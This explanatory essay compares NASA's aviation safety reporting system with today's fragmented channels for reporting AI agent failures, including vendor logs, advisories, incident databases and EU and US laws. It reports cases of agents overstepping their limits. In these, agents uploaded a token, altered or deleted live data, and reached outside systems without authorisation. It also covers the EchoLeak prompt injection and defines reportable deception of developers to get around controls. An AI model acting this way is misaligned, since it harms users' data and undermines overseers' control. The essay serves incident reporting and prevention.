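Every month, people who work in American aviation send thousands of reports of their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, even though pilots who admit a mistake could lose their license. Most of the reports describe events that stopped short of an accident. Nothing like ASRS exists for AI agents, so it is a useful standard for judging the places where people can report an agent's failure now.

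### How a pilot's mistake becomes a warning

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

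The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected to learn more if NASA collected the reports, because the FAA would then not know who wrote them. NASA took over in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for the system but has promised not to ask for the reports, and it may not use them to punish anyone unless they concern a crime or an accident.

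The system is confidential but not anonymous. Each form has a strip for the writer's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days and can phone the writer if something is unclear. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline.

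When a report describes a continuing danger, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, an alert led an FAA office to discover that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for waiting planes to circle. NASA has no power to order a correction, but the office promised one.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million in all and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Researchers can search the other reports in a public database, and a monthly newsletter retells the most instructive ones.

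This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but weaker evidence of how many accidents the system prevents, which NASA concedes nobody can know. NASA also warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

### Why people report events that ended well

The FAA gives people a selfish reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection applies only if the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unqualified, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years. A pilot therefore has reason to file a report before knowing whether anybody else noticed the mistake.

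The FAA's offer of protection excludes accidents, so it rewards people for reporting near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people tend to judge a near miss almost as favorably as a success, but a pilot who wants the protection has to treat it as something that went wrong and report it within ten days.

The FAA and NASA introduced the waiver together with confidentiality, an independent recipient and a simple form, so it is hard to say how much the waiver matters compared with the others. It would be the hardest of these to copy for agents. A hobbyist whose agent nearly deletes a folder has no license to protect. An employee who switched off the permission prompts may fear punishment, but only the employer can promise not to punish an honest report.

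### What companies record for themselves

Companies that make agents already collect near misses. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. In one entry, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

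Anthropic used cases from its log to decide what auto mode should block, so the log has probably made Claude Code safer. Other companies can learn only from the entries Anthropic chooses to publish. Similarly, United gave its 1974 warning only to its own pilots.

Companies sometimes publish more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic of agents that exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Both incidents involved the companies' own agents and affected other organizations, which would have made them hard to keep quiet. A company has much less reason to announce a deletion it caught in time.

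Users can also report failures directly, through a support form or a public bug tracker. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that people who send feedback to OpenAI can attach a conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the full record of what happened. This solves a problem Raymond saw in ordinary bug reports, where users leave out important background. But the company analyzes the failure in private, so outsiders can't check whether it found the right cause or did anything about it.

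Everyone, including rivals, can read a public tracker, but most reports contain only what the user noticed and was willing to post. Readers also have to find the important complaint among thousands of others. A clear description of Railway's deletion problem appeared on its support forum eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, but nobody outside Railway had much reason to read the forum.

### Security advisories

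People who find a security flaw have a much better way to report it. They can tell the company privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish an advisory. The flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international catalog of vulnerabilities so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem.

Some failures of AI agents can be reported to the vendor and fixed. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. They reported the flaw, now known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, to Microsoft, which fixed it. Anyone building an agent that reads email could then test for the same attack. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories lack the logs and technical details needed to determine why the attack worked and whether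 Microsoft's fix was enough.

Advisories are much less useful when an agent makes a mistake without any attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 487 public records of agent-related events. Researchers had privately reported 199 of these to a vendor first, and only two of those involved real harm. Another 92 were failures with no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm.

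These figures suggest that security researchers often reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone, while the public mostly hears of ordinary mistakes after someone has been harmed. A researcher can demonstrate a prompt injection on a test account, but a mistaken deletion seldom becomes public unless somebody loses something. The figures therefore don't show that ordinary mistakes are more dangerous than attacks. Users who had a near miss could report a mistake early, but they have no comparable custom of disclosing it.

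The registry also depends heavily on a few diligent people. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, more than any other site. If he had worked on something else that year, the same agents would have looked safer. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which gives them a reason to emphasize danger, but they warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates or rank vendors.

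### Public incident databases

Three collections try to cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone about harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. AIAAIC, whose editors also accept public submissions, covers controversies as well as incidents. On June 17, 2026, Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in AIAAIC. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, a monitor that finds incidents and hazards by grouping news stories.

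The AI Incident Database would accept a near miss, so an agent user could in principle use it as a pilot uses ASRS. But the three collections rely mostly on events that are already public, and none can protect the user in return for a report. The AI Incident Database lists its most frequent submitters on a leaderboard, which may encourage volunteers to search the news but is unlikely to appeal to someone who wants to describe a mistake at work.

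The larger weakness is that the records leave out details that would help engineers prevent a repeat. Kumar and colleagues tried to note what access each agent had to its tools, but could not do so for any of their 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources also didn't establish how the safeguards had performed. An engineer at another company might learn that an agent deleted a database, but not whether the user approved the command, whether the agent should have been able to run it, or whether a check failed.

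In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents that includes some of this information. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI directly caused the harm or only contributed to it. If regulators and databases all used it, they could combine their records more easily. But the framework doesn't oblige anyone to write a report, and people can't fill in details they never recorded.

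### What the law requires

Legislators can compel reports that companies would rather not make. The EU's AI Act has the widest duty. Its Article 73 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning roughly the companies that put them on the market, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list the events that count as serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
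- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days in most other cases. Providers do not have to report near misses.

Article 73's duty to report has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. But the EU has postponed most of the rules for the systems Article 73 covers, through an amending law that took effect on July 27, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The National Law Review explains that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products such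 as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. As of December 2026, the duty to report is in force but most of the requirements around it are not, and it may produce few reports until they are.

The postponed rules matter for reporting because they will require high-risk systems to log their activity and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the rules do not specify how to record an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory, or the tasks it hands to other agents. A company could keep the logs the law requires and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

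Under a separate EU duty, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 9 of the general-purpose AI code of practice sets out what to include. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. When one company makes both a model and a system built on it, reports about the system also go to the AI Office. This could help with agents such as Claude Code, because the same officials would receive reports about both the model and the program around it.

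California's SB 53 is aimed at disasters. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury resulting from tampering with a model's internal parameters, and the second is death or injury resulting from a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt, so it comes closest to a duty to report near misses.

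A developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that a later amendment replaced this with California's definition. The new wording would cover a single death after a loss of control, but still leaves out nearly everything in the agent cases users have made public.

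### One deleted database, eight channels

Suppose an eight-person firm sells music lessons online to customers in California and Europe. It asks a coding agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes the live customer database. The newest backup is a month old, and the firm spends $60,000 on refunds and rebuilding its records. Nobody is hurt and no attacker is involved. One company makes the agent and another makes the model inside it.

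| Channel | Does the deletion qualify? | Who reports it? | Who sees the report? | Would another vendor learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's public bug tracker | Yes | The firm, if it chooses | Anyone | Only by reading the tracker |
| Vendor's private log | Probably, if the vendor hears of it | The vendor's staff | The vendor's staff | Only if the vendor publishes it |
| Security advisory or CVE number | Probably not, unless someone finds a security flaw | The firm, a researcher or a vendor | Anyone | Yes |
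| AI Incident Database or AIAAIC | Yes, if there is a public account | Anyone | Anyone | Possibly, but with few technical details |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if the press covers it | Journalists, in effect | Anyone | Possibly, but with few technical details |
| Article 73 of the AI Act | Probably not, since the agent is not a high-risk system | The agent's provider | A national authority | Only if the authority tells others |
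| EU code for general-purpose models | Probably not, since the harm is too small | The model's provider | The AI Office | Only if the office tells others |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The frontier developer | State officials | No |

None of these AI laws requires the firm itself to report anything. If the firm handles Europeans' personal data, privacy law may require it to notify a data protection authority, because accidentally destroying such data can count as a breach. But that authority's job is to protect the people the data is about, and it has no particular reason to warn companies that make agents.

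The firm's owner would therefore be choosing among voluntary channels while trying to save the business. The owner might complain to the vendor, hoping to recover data or money. Reporting the deletion to a database would bring no such benefit, and customers might see the report. A rival vendor would most likely hear of the deletion through an angry post that happened to spread, as Railway's competitors heard of PocketOS.

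If hidden instructions on a web page had caused the agent to delete the records, a security researcher could have reported the flaw, and the resulting advisory would have reached every vendor that follows such advisories, even though the customers would have lost the same data. If the hosting company had restored the database within an hour, the relieved owner might have gone back to work without reporting the near miss, and others would not have learned of the risk.

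### What a useful report would contain

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for finding out why an agent failed. It separates causes in how developers built the agent, causes in the circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. In the music firm's case, the program around the model may have let a delete command run without confirmation. The firm may have given the agent a token with too many permissions. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. All three could be true at once, and a different party could fix each one.

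To choose among these explanations, an investigator would need a log of the agent's prompts, reasoning, actions and tool results, along with its exact version and what its tools allowed it to do. Ezell and colleagues expect a public report to contain only the versions, a description of the tools, and a log with the sensitive parts removed. The developer would keep the complete records and give them to investigators if the incident were serious enough.

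This division seems sensible, but it works only if the records still exist when someone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic ordinarily kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and it had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. When the developer discovered from a bill six months later that an agent had chosen an expensive database, a 30-day copy would have been long gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles purchases or other risky tasks, even if nobody has reported a problem.

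Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents, and would add further details to reports. An attacker may plant an instruction in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later, so investigators need a record of what the agent stored and when. They also need to know which agent passed a task to which, and with what authority. The experts' work also raises the question of what reports are for, because an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs different evidence from a lawyer who wants to prove who caused it. A form that tries to satisfy both may be too long for people to fill in.

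Ezell and colleagues, citing Longpre and colleagues, call some of the new reporting processes underdeveloped. Their example is a draft of the EU code under which companies were to report the chain of events and the root cause, with no guidance on how to find a root cause or what evidence to use.

Others want to copy aviation's institutions as well as its forms. Chatzipanagiotis, as summarized in *Beyond Training* (2026), argues that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability for them and set up independent bodies to investigate. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase would also require companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor, and let the public report voluntarily. The requirement would cover the music firm's case, but only if the agent's vendor found out about the deletion.

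### Objections to asking for more reports

The simplest objection is that people would send far more reports than anyone could read. Suppose ten million people each run 750 agent sessions a year, one session in 1,000 includes a near miss, and people report a tenth of those. They would file 62,500 reports a month, about seven times as many as the 8,846 NASA received in February 2026. OpenClaw's volunteers struggled with a small fraction of that number, partly because many of their reports seemed to come from AI tools.

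A reporting center would not need to study every report in full. NASA sorts all of its reports, combines those about the same event, and selects only some for full analysis. An agent center could look first for severe cases and then study a random tenth of the rest, about 6,250 reports a month. A problem responsible for 1% of those reports would still appear about 60 times. NASA also takes each sender's name and later gives it back. Doing the same would help against floods of machine-written reports, because analysts could contact the sender and discard the report if nobody could answer their questions.

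Automated monitoring finds many failures, and companies might argue that it costs less than relying on people to find them. But Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors are also poor at detecting harm outside the system, such as when a customer turns up for a lesson that is no longer in the records.

Liability is a harder problem, because a company that records exactly how its agent destroyed someone's data has produced evidence for a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues think uncertainty about liability discourages full reports. Honest companies may also look worse than secretive ones. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with well-developed disclosure programs are more visible in their registry, so a customer who compared vendors by counting records might avoid the most open one.

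In aviation, the FAA promises not to punish a pilot on the basis of a report, but it can still investigate an event it hears about elsewhere, and its promise does not cover accidents or claims by injured passengers. Legislators could make it safer to report agent failures with a similar rule, under which nobody could use the report itself as evidence but victims, including bystanders, could still sue on the basis of other records. This rule would do little to protect the vendor's reputation. The best way to do that is probably to publish lessons without naming the company, at least when nobody was harmed.

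Privacy is a greater obstacle to reporting agent failures than to pilots' reports. An analyst can easily delete the names from a pilot's short account, but removing identifying details from an agent's log is much harder. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after someone has tried to anonymize it. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a central store of such logs would attract attackers because it would show which agents fail and how.

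For near misses, a reporting center could avoid most of this by not routinely collecting logs. A user could spend five minutes answering questions about what the agent was supposed to do, what it tried to do, what it had access to, whether approval prompts were on, and who or what stopped it. The answers would supply the details about access and safeguards that Kumar and colleagues could rarely find. Analysts could ask the user for parts of the log in the few cases that needed them.

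Publishing failures could also help people who want to cause them, as may have happened when researchers described the flaw in Trust Wallet. This is a good reason to delay publishing a prompt injection until vendors have fixed it, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy. In that case there is no attacker to inform, and other users may be about to give their own agents the same access.
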